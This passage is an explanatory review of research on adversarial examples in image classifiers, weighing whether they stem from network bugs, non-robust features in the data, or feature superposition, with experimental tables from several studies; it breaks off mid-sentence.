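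Shamir and colleagues treat photographs as lying on a curved sheet, the image manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. An input's height is its distance above or below the sheet, so all real photographs have height 0. They argue that training first pulls the decision boundary close to the sheet and then makes shallow dimples in the boundary, so that it passes just below images of one class and just above images of the other. The network's score changes steeply with height, and a tiny vertical move is enough to cross the boundary.

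They use the classes "cat" and "guacamole". Suppose that the network labels everything above the boundary "cat".

1. The first network's boundary passes at height $-\varepsilon$ beneath the cats and $+\varepsilon$ above the guacamole.
2. An attack moves the cats down to $-2\varepsilon$ and the guacamole up to $+2\varepsilon$, and the labels are swapped.
3. The second network's boundary must pass above the lowered cats, now labelled "guacamole", and below the raised guacamole, now labelled "cat". If it passes at a distance of $\varepsilon$ from each, it lies at $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$, where the first boundary was.
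4. A real cat, at height 0, is above this boundary, so the second network labels it "cat".

If this account is right, a network can learn from mislabelled examples even though height is the same for all real photographs and so cannot predict their labels. This challenges the argument that learning should fail in World 1. But the result depends on where the second network puts its boundary. A flat boundary at height 0 would also separate the training images perfectly, but every real photograph would lie exactly on that boundary.

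Shamir and colleagues' explanation therefore requires the boundary to cling to the shifted images. They showed clinging in two- and three-dimensional simulations. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they found that the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. That distance was already small before training, so this is fairly weak evidence for their model.

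They also tested which way attacks move real images. They approximated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They then split each perturbation into a part along the sheet and a part at right angles to it. In the examples they show, the part at right angles was almost enough by itself to change the label. The part along the sheet hardly affected the logits, even though it made meaningful-looking changes, such as darkening parts of an 8 to make it look like a 2.

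However, an autoencoder discards fine detail, so a faint pattern that differs between real cats and real dogs could end up in the part at right angles to the sheet. Engstrom and colleagues discuss an experiment by Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer in which models learned to classify images from only their high-frequency components (the finest detail). If such detail predicts the label, then real photographs do vary in height above the sheet, and that height is a useful non-robust feature. Shamir and colleagues call the two accounts complementary and associate the directions off the sheet with non-robust features, but they leave open why perturbations transfer between networks.

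### Perturbations built not to transfer

Nakkiran looked for adversarial examples that are only bugs. An ordinary attack that turns a dog into a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky, and other networks respond to blue as well. To avoid such shared features, Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18s, $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$, from different random starting weights. The attack then searched for an image $x'$ within the budget that minimizes

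$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

The first term makes the attacked network $f$ predict the target class $t$, and the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the correct class $y$. Nakkiran also repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these perturbations. The table gives percentages for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5, five times the $\ell_2$ budget Ilyas and colleagues used. An attack succeeds if the network predicts the target class.

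| Attack | Success on attacked network | Success on a new network | Retrained network: correct labels | Retrained network: labels under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, ordinary PGD | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| $\ell_\infty$, non-transferring | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| $\ell_2$, ordinary PGD | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| $\ell_2$, non-transferring | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

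The new perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time but rarely fooled a network outside the original ten. Networks retrained on them learned to match the visible content to the swapped labels. Nakkiran concludes that ordinary PGD finds perturbations that carry real signal, but that perturbations that exploit model errors are also abundant.

This experiment also counts against a strong version of the distillation objection. The labels in Nakkiran's dataset match the attacked network's predictions about 99% of the time. If matching labels were enough to copy a network, the network trained on this dataset should have learned the original's ability to classify photographs, but its accuracy was below chance.

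The perturbations could still contain useful signal despite the low accuracy, because the second term in the loss rewards any change that makes the other ten networks more confident in the correct class. A perturbed dog image may therefore contain extra faint dog features, which retraining pairs with the wrong label. Even so, the attacked network predicted the target class while similar networks did not, so it must have had weaknesses they did not share.

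Engstrom and colleagues agree that such bugs exist and say they never meant to claim otherwise. They claim that fixing bugs will not remove adversarial examples that come from useful features. They also argue that if PGD had only leaked a little non-robust signal into the images, the retrained network would mostly have followed the swapped labels. Instead, its predictions matched the correct labels 43.7% of the time and the swapped labels 16.2%. With Nakkiran's ordinary $\ell_\infty$ attack, the result was reversed, at 23.7% for the correct labels and 40.4% for the swapped ones. In both experiments, ordinary perturbations carried useful signal, but whether a network relies more on that signal than on robust features seems to depend on the set-up.

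### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also built a dataset in which no faint pattern predicts the label. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and either all black (−1) or all white (1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each value. A tenth of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can tell black from white even if an attacker changes every value by almost 0.9.

Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but by the end of training, changing each value by 0.01 was enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. In Nakkiran's explanation, training first finds the sensible boundary, but fitting the wrong labels later requires a function that changes very steeply.

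Several theorems support the link between memorised label errors and adversarial vulnerability. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) points out that a classifier that fits a wrong label is wrong at that training point, so the point is an adversarial example for nearby inputs. As the training set grows, such points appear close to every input. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) gives conditions under which even a little label noise makes any classifier that fits its training data perfectly vulnerable. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) extends the result to all input distributions on a bounded region, when the label errors are uniformly random.

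Closeness to mislabelled images does not fully explain Nakkiran's result. Because of the noise, even the nearest mislabelled training image of the same colour typically differs from a test image by about 0.19 in at least one value, which is 19 times the change that flipped the label. The network's errors therefore extend well beyond the images it memorised. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* gives an example in which the kind of function a model tends to learn makes label noise much more harmful, and something similar may have happened here.

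Label noise is probably not the main cause of vulnerability on photographs. Experiments in the same paper suggest that natural label errors do less damage than uniformly random ones, and *How benign is benign overfitting?* notes that practical classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised noise alone would make them. Engstrom and colleagues welcome the squares as a demonstration of bugs, but add that networks trained on the squares without label noise or overfitting are not vulnerable, so the data matter here too.

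### Sorting adversarial examples by transfer

Nakkiran had to modify the attack to find bugs, which leaves open how often ordinary attacks exploit them. Crawford and colleagues tried to measure this in 2026. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same architecture and training procedure but different random starting weights. They averaged the four networks' predicted probabilities to get $\tilde f$ and calculated

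$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho}$$

Here $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The divisor $\rho$ is the average distance between ordinary images from the original class and those from the target class. A score of 1 means the perturbation changed the four networks' predictions as much as swapping in a real image of the target class would. A score near 0 means their predictions hardly changed, so the example is probably a bug in the attacked network.

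The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. Crawford and colleagues used targeted PGD with 100 steps and an $\ell_\infty$ budget. A dash means they report no figure for that budget.

| Budget | Standard training | Sharpness-aware training | Standard training on robust dataset | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | 27.8 | – | – |
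| 3/255 | 39.6 | 16.2 | 40.3 | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 30.9 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | – | – | – | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | – | – | – | 3.5 |

For a standard network, most successful attacks at the smallest perturbation budget were bugs by this measure, but almost none were at 8/255, the usual benchmark budget. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than manipulating a non-robust feature, but that gradient attacks tend to manipulate such features when the budget is large enough. The trend was the same on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, where the share of bugs fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

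The shares depend on the cutoff. At 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10, but only 23.1% scored below 0.01. Even a score just above 0.10 means the other networks responded only slightly. In Nakkiran's test at 8/255, only about half of ordinary perturbations made a new network predict the target class, although the two set-ups differ. Crawford and colleagues describe bugs and features as the ends of a continuous range.

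The measure also assumes that networks trained from different starting weights learn the same useful features but have different bugs. If all five networks shared a bug, the measure would count it as a feature. Crawford and colleagues tested this assumption in two ways, first by repeating Nakkiran's retraining experiment. Networks trained on non-transferring perturbations reached 11.3% accuracy with random labels and 7.8% with the fixed rule, so perturbations that score low on the measure did not help new networks classify real photographs.

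Second, they altered the adversarial examples with the same random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. A network trained on such altered images should learn to use features that survive the alterations. At a budget of 16/255, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label after the changes. Only 3.9% of the non-transferring examples did, and 85.7% went back to their original label. This fits the idea that the non-transferring examples exploit small, irregular flaws. But the attack that produced them had to satisfy two competing goals, so they may also have been closer to the decision boundary and easier to push back across it.

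Crawford and colleagues found that the loss rises steeply around bugs, while its shape around feature-based adversarial examples is more like that around ordinary photographs. This suggested a test with sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that keeps the loss low even when someone slightly changes the network's weights $w$:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|e\| \le \rho} L(w + e,\, x,\, y) \right]$$

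Here $\rho$ limits the size of the weight change $e$ and is unrelated to the divisor above. As the table shows, the method reduced the share of bugs. It also raised accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%, but accuracy at 8/255 was still below 1%.

They also measured the smallest change needed to manipulate the features the networks share. It averaged about 3 colour steps per pixel value for both standard and sharpness-aware training, compared with 13 for adversarial training. Sharpness-aware training therefore seems to remove bugs but leave the non-robust features about as fragile as before. This supports the claim by Engstrom and colleagues that fixing bugs would not end adversarial vulnerability.

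The same measure helps to explain why standard training on the robust dataset gave only 2.0% accuracy under attack at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Over 90% of successful attacks of this size on the network trained on the robust dataset scored above 0.10, so most of them seemed to use non-robust features. This counts against another possible explanation, that adversarial training also protects against bugs and the robust dataset does not pass on that protection.

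As a further check, Crawford and colleagues used that network's features to build another "robust" dataset in the same way. The new images looked like those in the non-robust dataset, with the starting photograph still visible and little sign of the labeled class. Crawford and colleagues conclude that standard training had found non-robust features even in the data meant to exclude them, and that a dataset alone does not determine which features a network learns.

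## Are non-robust features real properties of images or shortcuts of one training method?

If two networks can learn different features from the same photographs, a pattern that helps one may be useless to the other. People who say that a network "genuinely uses" a non-robust feature may mean that the network is sensitive to it or relies on it. They may also mean that the feature has shared usefulness, meaning that it belongs to the things in the photographs, so other kinds of learner could use it to recognize them too.

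An attack alone shows only that a network is sensitive to a pattern, as Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations illustrate. The mislabelled-data experiments of Ilyas and colleagues also show reliance on the patterns, at least in the new network. But both of their networks were supervised, meaning they learned by predicting labels, as were the networks in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. To find out whether the patterns are also useful to other kinds of learners, someone has to test one.

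### Artefacts that carry information

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, proposes that some non-robust features are artefacts, systematic patterns that arise from the way an instrument interacts with the world. This possibility comes from the philosophy of science, and the debate over bugs and features leaves it out. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn itself doesn't change. The shift will mislead someone who doesn't know its cause, but anyone who does can use it to work out the train's speed.

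A closer comparison is the Gibbs phenomenon. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots by about 9% of the jump, and adding more waves narrows the overshoot but never removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but misrepresents the signal's value there. Buckner points out that it could help someone time the phases of a heartbeat but lead someone calibrating a pacemaker's voltage to make a serious mistake. A non-robust feature might likewise predict labels well and still be a by-product of how networks process images.

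Buckner allows that some non-robust features may be real patterns that networks detect and people miss. Similarly, many animals have four kinds of colour receptor and see real contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people cannot. "Artefact" is also hard to define, because the same overshoot is useful for one purpose and an error for another.

The "riddle" in the title comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so the evidence alone doesn't explain why scientists should prefer "green". W. V. Quine answered that evolution has fitted human senses to pick out features that support good predictions. Non-robust features lack this evolutionary support, because adversarial perturbations by definition change a network's output without changing people's judgments. But Quine also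 expected mature sciences to move beyond people's natural sense of similarity, so a feature that no one can see might still be useful to science.

Buckner suggests triangulation, which sociologists use when they don't fully trust any of their methods. Researchers would apply many different learning methods to the same data, and a feature that appeared repeatedly would be less likely to be an artefact. It is hard to know which aspects of the methods to vary.

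### Four ways of learning from the same images

Three years later, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, ran what amounts to a triangulation test. They compared four training methods:

- Supervised learning trains a network to predict labels.
- Contrastive learning trains it to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image.
- Masked image modelling hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in.
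- Diffusion training adds random noise to an image and trains the network to remove it.

Only supervised learning needs labels. To find out what the other networks had learned, the team trained a linear classifier on their internal activations and measured its accuracy. If $U(g, T)$ is the accuracy that method $T$ reaches when it learns from features $g$ alone, and $U(T)$ is its accuracy when it learns from the original images, the relative usefulness of $g$ across a set of methods is the worst ratio:

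$$\min_{T} \frac{U(g, T)}{U(T)}$$

Li and colleagues made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, by copying features from supervised networks onto unrelated images. The table gives the ratios they report.

| Data and features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion | Reported worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 | 0.791 |
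| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 | 0.672 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 | 0.134 |

The reported worst scores for Tiny-ImageNet do not match the smallest entries in their rows, 0.691 and 0.074. Whichever figures are right, the robust features did far better.

On CIFAR-10, the supervised network did slightly better with the non-robust features than with the robust ones, while the other three methods lost about half or more of their accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images so that a network associates it with a label.

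Further experiments fit this conclusion. When the team extracted non-robust features from networks trained by the other methods, each method again worked best with features from its own network. Features from a contrastive network gave 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with contrastive learning but 19% with supervised learning; guessing would give 10%. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks of different architectures but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same.

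As Li and colleagues acknowledge, though, the distinction between methods is not absolute. Attacks on the contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which only pushed the network's output for the altered image away from its output for the original, lowered accuracy to 33.2%, and a direct attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. The ratios in the table are also well above what guessing would produce, which is 0.125 for a method that reaches 80% accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images.

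The robust features also gave low accuracy under attack. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 4/255, supervised training on a robust version of CIFAR-10 gave 3.5% accuracy, and the worst of the four methods gave 0.2%. Supervised results also depended on how the team altered the images during training. With another robust dataset and an $\ell_2$ attack, accuracy was 8.2% with no alterations and 20.8% with random flips, crops and colour changes.

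### Why a shortcut can still matter to the network

Poor transfer between training methods is evidence that non-robust features aren't useful across methods, but a network can still rely on them, just as a network with a backdoor relies on the planted pattern whenever it appears. The non-robust features in the CIFAR-10 test photographs differ from a backdoor because nobody planted them. Networks that learned these features from mislabelled images still classified the test photographs far better than chance, so the patterns must be in the photographs in some form, even if few kinds of learner pick them up.

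An artificial example shows how this can happen. Suppose a photograph consists of two numbers. The first is a shape, $a$, which is 1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. The second is a faint texture, $b$, which is 0.03 or −0.03 and always matches the label. A supervised network can use $b$ to classify every photograph correctly. A network that must reconstruct each photograph from a single number will keep $a$, because losing $a$ adds a squared error of 1 and losing $b$ adds only 0.0009. A linear classifier given only $a$ is right 90% of the time.

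In the non-robust version of this dataset, $b$ still matches the label but $a$ is random. The supervised network again learns to classify every ordinary photograph correctly. The reconstructing network again keeps $a$, so its classifier performs at chance. The texture therefore fails the test of usefulness across methods. Yet the supervised network relies on it, and would lose ten percentage points of accuracy if it had to use the shape instead.

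Something similar may explain part of the result for real images. Nothing in training without labels favours a faint pattern over the visible content, and contrastive learning trains a network to ignore anything that the alterations destroy. Li and colleagues also kept each non-robust image within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5 from its starting photograph but set no limit for the robust images. The non-robust images were therefore almost ordinary photographs, and the unlabelled methods should have learned a good deal about their visible content. By their account, however, the team trained the linear classifier on the same edited images, whose labels did not match that content. Their formula specifies the best linear classifier on the original data, which could have produced much higher scores.

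The score also depends on which methods are on the list, because it is the minimum across them. Adding a method can lower the score but never raise it. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) accepts the finding as a challenge to the theory of Ilyas and colleagues, which researchers had developed mainly for supervised networks. That is a fair reading if the theory is about patterns that any learner would find. The finding does not contradict the narrower claim that supervised classifiers get some of their accuracy from these patterns.

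### Small parts of meaningful patterns

A non-robust feature might also be a small part of something people recognize. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, by Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, distinguishes features that respond to accidental regularities in a dataset from features that respond to small parts of a meaningful pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose. The texture feature is non-robust because a tiny change can erase the texture, but it still indicates a dog. The paper calls such features entangled with robust ones.

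Springer and colleagues looked for entanglement by combining two methods from Ilyas and colleagues. They trained networks on mislabelled adversarial examples, then used the copying procedure to rebuild the test images so that only robust features should predict the label. If non-robust features were unrelated to robust ones, a network that had learned only non-robust features should do no better than chance on these images.

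With the stricter fixed relabelling rule, accuracy should fall below chance unless the features are entangled. On CIFAR-10 it was barely above chance, at 11% to 14% depending on how robust the source network was. On a nine-class version of ImageNet it was 22% to 24%, about twice chance.

The ImageNet result is reasonable evidence for entanglement if the rebuilt images contain only robust features. That assumption is doubtful, since Crawford and colleagues found that standard training could still pick up non-robust features from images made in much the same way. Some of the accuracy may come from leftover non-robust features.

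Entanglement would help explain why features transfer poorly even if they are real. A dog's nose, fur and whiskers all indicate a dog, so two networks can each learn a different part and classify equally well. Springer and colleagues expected networks to share more of their robust features than their non-robust ones. They tested networks on photographs altered to copy activations from a source network. A standard network classified 58% of these images correctly when the source was another standard network, 80% when it was slightly robust, and 56% when it was much more robust. But images made from a standard network still look much like their starting photographs, and this misleading content may have lowered the 58% figure.

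Springer and colleagues found a similar pattern in attacks. Perturbations aimed at a chosen class seldom fooled networks of other architectures when they were made on a standard network, but succeeded much more often when they were made on a slightly robust one. A feature that is just robust enough to survive small changes may therefore be more widely shared across networks than one that isn't.

### Do people respond to the same perturbations?

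People learn to see very differently from image classifiers, so they provide another test. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which labels a machine would give to images designed to fool it. They guessed right more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues (2020) replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak and varied widely between people and images. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial cues such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When the team controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to nearly chance.

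Many of those images, such as collages and television static, were plainly strange. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested small perturbations of ordinary photographs. They made the perturbations with a group of networks and limited the change in each colour value to 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255. In their most informative experiment, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph side by side, each perturbed towards a different class. For example, one copy was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", although the photograph showed neither. Participants took as long as they liked to choose the copy that looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck.

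Both copies showed the same scene, so participants could not answer from its visible content. This answers much of the objection by Dujmović and colleagues. Asking about both classes also ruled out a preference for the less distorted copy as the explanation. On average across the four sizes, people chose the copy that the networks favoured about 55% to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

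The effect was reliable even at 2 colour steps, but it was small. People followed the perturbation in 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to make the perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues note that inattentive participants would pull the human figure towards 50%, but they attribute most of the gap to real differences between people and networks. When participants classified single perturbed photographs, they made few mistakes even at 16 steps.

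This experiment measures human sensitivity, but it doesn't show that people use the same patterns to recognize real cats. The patterns also may not be non-robust features, because a perturbation towards "cat" can strengthen faint cat-like edges as well as patterns that nobody could recognize. In a further experiment, participants chose perturbations from a self-attention network, which compares distant parts of an image directly, more often than those from a convolutional network, which builds up from small neighbouring areas. The self-attention network's perturbations contained more edges, and participants tended to prefer the copy with stronger edges.

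People may therefore have been responding to weak versions of shapes they already use, which would fit the entanglement account. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. A different mechanism may apply to networks that resist small attacks. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), images that fool state-of-the-art networks often fool people too, so a person may no longer give them their original label, in which case they are not really adversarial examples.

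### Photographs that mislead without an attack

All these experiments altered the images or their labels before measuring the effect. In *Natural Jammers* (October 2026), Zhang and colleagues instead used unmodified photographs, comparing standard networks with mildly robust ones on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They call an image "jammed" if the standard network gets it wrong and the robust one gets it right, and they propose that non-robust features mislead the standard network on such images.

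For a ResNet-50 and a version trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations of size 1, the counts were:

| | Robust network right | Robust network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network right | 33,071 | 5,002 |
| Standard network wrong | 2,140 | 9,787 |

The 2,140 jammed images make up 4.3% of the total, and the share reached 5.0% for other mildly robust networks.

Zhang and colleagues then filtered out high spatial frequencies, which carry fine detail. The standard network now correctly classified 31.8% of the jammed images and 85.1% of the images that both networks had originally got right. With a stronger filter, it correctly classified only 23.7% of the 5,002 images that it alone had originally got right.

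Zhang and colleagues also transplanted the fine detail of jammed images onto images that both networks had classified correctly. If the fine detail alone caused the wrong label, the standard network should often have given the new image that label, but it did so for only 0.17% of pairs. When they split a jammed image into coarse and fine parts and recombined them, the wrong label returned 99.9% of the time. They conclude that the fine detail causes the error only in combination with the coarse structure of its own image.

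These tests show that the standard network is sensitive to fine detail in ordinary photographs. It is less clear whether the tests identify a misleading feature, because any two imperfect networks will disagree on some images. If these two had made their mistakes independently, 16.8% of the images would have been jammed, about four times the actual figure. A natural control would be to train a second standard network from different starting weights and count how many images it gets right that the first one got wrong.

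The way the team selected the images also affects the filtering result. The standard network starts with 0% accuracy on jammed images, so any change can only raise it. On average, it gave its wrong answers on these images a probability of about 52%, which suggests that many were close calls that a small alteration could change. Cropping 2% of each image and enlarging the rest, for example, removed 738 images from the jammed set and added 873 new ones.

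The set of jammed images also depends on the networks. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between two jammed sets by dividing the number of images in both by the number in at least one. The overlap was 40% to 47% when they changed only the perturbation budget used to train the robust network, and typically below 15% between architectures. They therefore describe jamming as a property of the model and the data together. This fits the evidence better than the idea that jamming comes from a misleading pattern in the photograph that would fool any network.

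The same counts give a rough idea of how much accuracy is at stake. The standard network correctly classified 5,002 images that the robust one got wrong, and got 2,140 wrong that the robust one classified correctly, a net advantage of 5.7 percentage points. This difference doesn't measure the standard network's reliance on non-robust features, since it may also have used them on the 33,071 images that both networks got right. It still recognized 85.1% of those images after the filter removed the finest detail, so it didn't need that detail for most of them. However, non-robust features can also lie in the coarser frequencies that the filter leaves in place.

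## An explanation from inside the network: features that share directions

A layer of a neural network has a fixed number of dimensions, but photographs have far more properties that could help classify them. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found evidence that superposition can make networks vulnerable to small perturbations, because changing one feature also shifts the values the network computes for others.

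"Feature" has a narrower meaning here than in the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, which covers any function from the input to a number. Elhage and colleagues considered that definition but didn't adopt it, because it counts a mixture such as "cat plus car" as a feature just like "cat". They meant properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They suppose that a smaller network represents each of these properties as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. Without some such restriction, every layer would have unlimited features, and saying that features outnumber dimensions would be meaningless.

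### Three features in two dimensions

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a layer with two dimensions and three features, whose directions have length 1 and lie 120° apart:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The layer's activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. The dot product of any two different directions is −1/2, so each reading also includes minus half the sum of the other two features' values. This unwanted part is called interference.

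| Features present, each with value 1 | Raw readings | Readings after a rectifier |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The rectifier removes the interference when only one feature is present, so the readings are exact. When all three are present at equal strength, the activation is the same as when none is present.

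Sharing a dimension reduces the network's error if features rarely occur together. Suppose a layer has one dimension for two features, each of which has the value 1 on 5% of inputs, independently, and 0 otherwise. If the network stores one feature and always reads the other as 0, its average squared error is 0.05. If it stores them in opposite directions, it errs only when both are present, and the average falls to 0.005, so training favours sharing the dimension.

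### How small pushes add up

An attacker can produce combinations that ordinary photographs almost never contain. If $a_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and every direction has length 1, the reading of feature $j$ is

$$w_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(w_j \cdot w_i)$$

where $h$ is the activation. Suppose a layer stores 401 features in 200 dimensions. However the directions are arranged, at least one pair must have a dot product of about 0.05 or more in absolute value. Let a target feature have a dot product of 0.05 with half of the other features and −0.05 with the rest.

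If a photograph contains five of the other features at strength 1, they shift the target's reading by at most 0.25. The network can hide this by subtracting 0.25 before the rectifier. But an attacker who moves each of the 400 other features by only 0.05, always in the helpful direction, shifts the reading by

$$400 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 1$$

The network then reads the target as 0.75, although the target is absent and the attacker never changed it.

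This is the dual-norm calculation from earlier, with features in place of pixels. If the attacker can change each feature, including the target, by up to 0.05, interference increases the largest possible shift from 0.05 to 1.05, a factor of 21. Under an $\ell_2$ limit on the features, the factor is only $\sqrt{2}$. A real attacker changes pixels, so the danger also depends on how much a small pixel change can shift the features.

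### Superposition and vulnerability in toy models

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of feature values $x$ and then reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU is the rectifier, and the columns of $W$ are the feature directions. When features were usually present, the networks stored only as many as they had dimensions, in directions at right angles to each other, but when features were rare, the networks stored more of them in overlapping directions.

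The team then attacked the networks by changing each input by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data might not reduce this vulnerability, because overlapping directions can be the best solution even with unlimited data.

Attacks by gradient descent often failed on the sparsest inputs, because the rectifiers output zero 99% of the time and passed back no gradient. Elhage and colleagues had to calculate the attacks from the weights instead. A zero input gradient at one point therefore does not guarantee that a network resists small changes. They were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

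*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis, makes the stronger suggestion that superposition may be the main cause. Their toy networks stored up to 100 features in 20 hidden units, and they intervened in both directions:

- **Changing superposition:** they trained 30 networks on data with different levels of sparsity. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 under the attack of Elhage and colleagues.
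- **Changing robustness:** they trained networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones.

The first intervention changes the data as well as the superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should bias the result against their hypothesis, since sparser inputs switch on fewer rectifiers and so give an attack fewer routes through the network. Contrary to the overall trend, vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, where each feature interferes with only one other. The number of features per dimension therefore doesn't fully determine how vulnerable a network is.

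### Indirect measurements in larger networks

In a ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis could change robustness but couldn't set the amount of superposition. They also couldn't measure superposition directly, because nobody has a list of the network's features. As a proxy, they used the error of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations by adding up a few directions from a large learned set.

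Gorton and Lewis compared ImageNet networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks of size 0, 1, 3 and 5. Autoencoders allowed the same number of directions rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other cause. But a robust network's activations may vary along fewer dimensions, which could make them easier to rebuild whether or not the features overlap less. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested for such confounds.

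Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder directions were active. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 on ordinary images to 351 under PGD. Attacks that push many features at once would produce this rise, but any unusual activation might also need more directions to describe it. A single-step attack raised the average only to 128, so not every perturbation has this effect.

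Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used autoencoders too but got a different answer. They calculated each direction's share $p_i$ of the total activation and defined the effective number of features as

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

Four directions with equal shares count as four features, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as about 2.6. In ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced this count by up to half in early layers but raised it as much as fourfold in late ones. Across the experiments, adversarial training tended to reduce the count when the task was hard or the network narrow, and to increase it when the task was easy or the network wide.

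The two results may be compatible, since ImageNet is a harder task than CIFAR-10. But Bereska and colleagues show that a network can become more robust while its measured superposition increases, contrary to the simplest version of the theory. Their measure depends on how well the autoencoder recovers the features, and it does not show which features interfere. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) notes that features can overlap with little interference if they rarely occur together, and that networks may even benefit from overlap between correlated features.

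### Calculating the attack from the weights

Stevinson and colleagues avoided autoencoders by studying the last layer of a classifier, where the feature directions are known. Each class $c$ has a list of weights $w_c$, and its logit is $w_c \cdot h$, where $h$ is the input to that layer. In a standard ResNet-18 for ImageNet, $h$ has 512 dimensions and there are 1,000 classes, so the class directions cannot all be at right angles to one another.

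They first built an artificial task. The input is divided into blocks, one per class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. Because this rule gives the right answer for any input, they could check that an attack had not changed the true class. The network compresses the input to $h = Ex$, with fewer dimensions than classes, and then computes the logits. The $\ell_2$ perturbation that most increases class $b$'s logit relative to class $a$'s is proportional to

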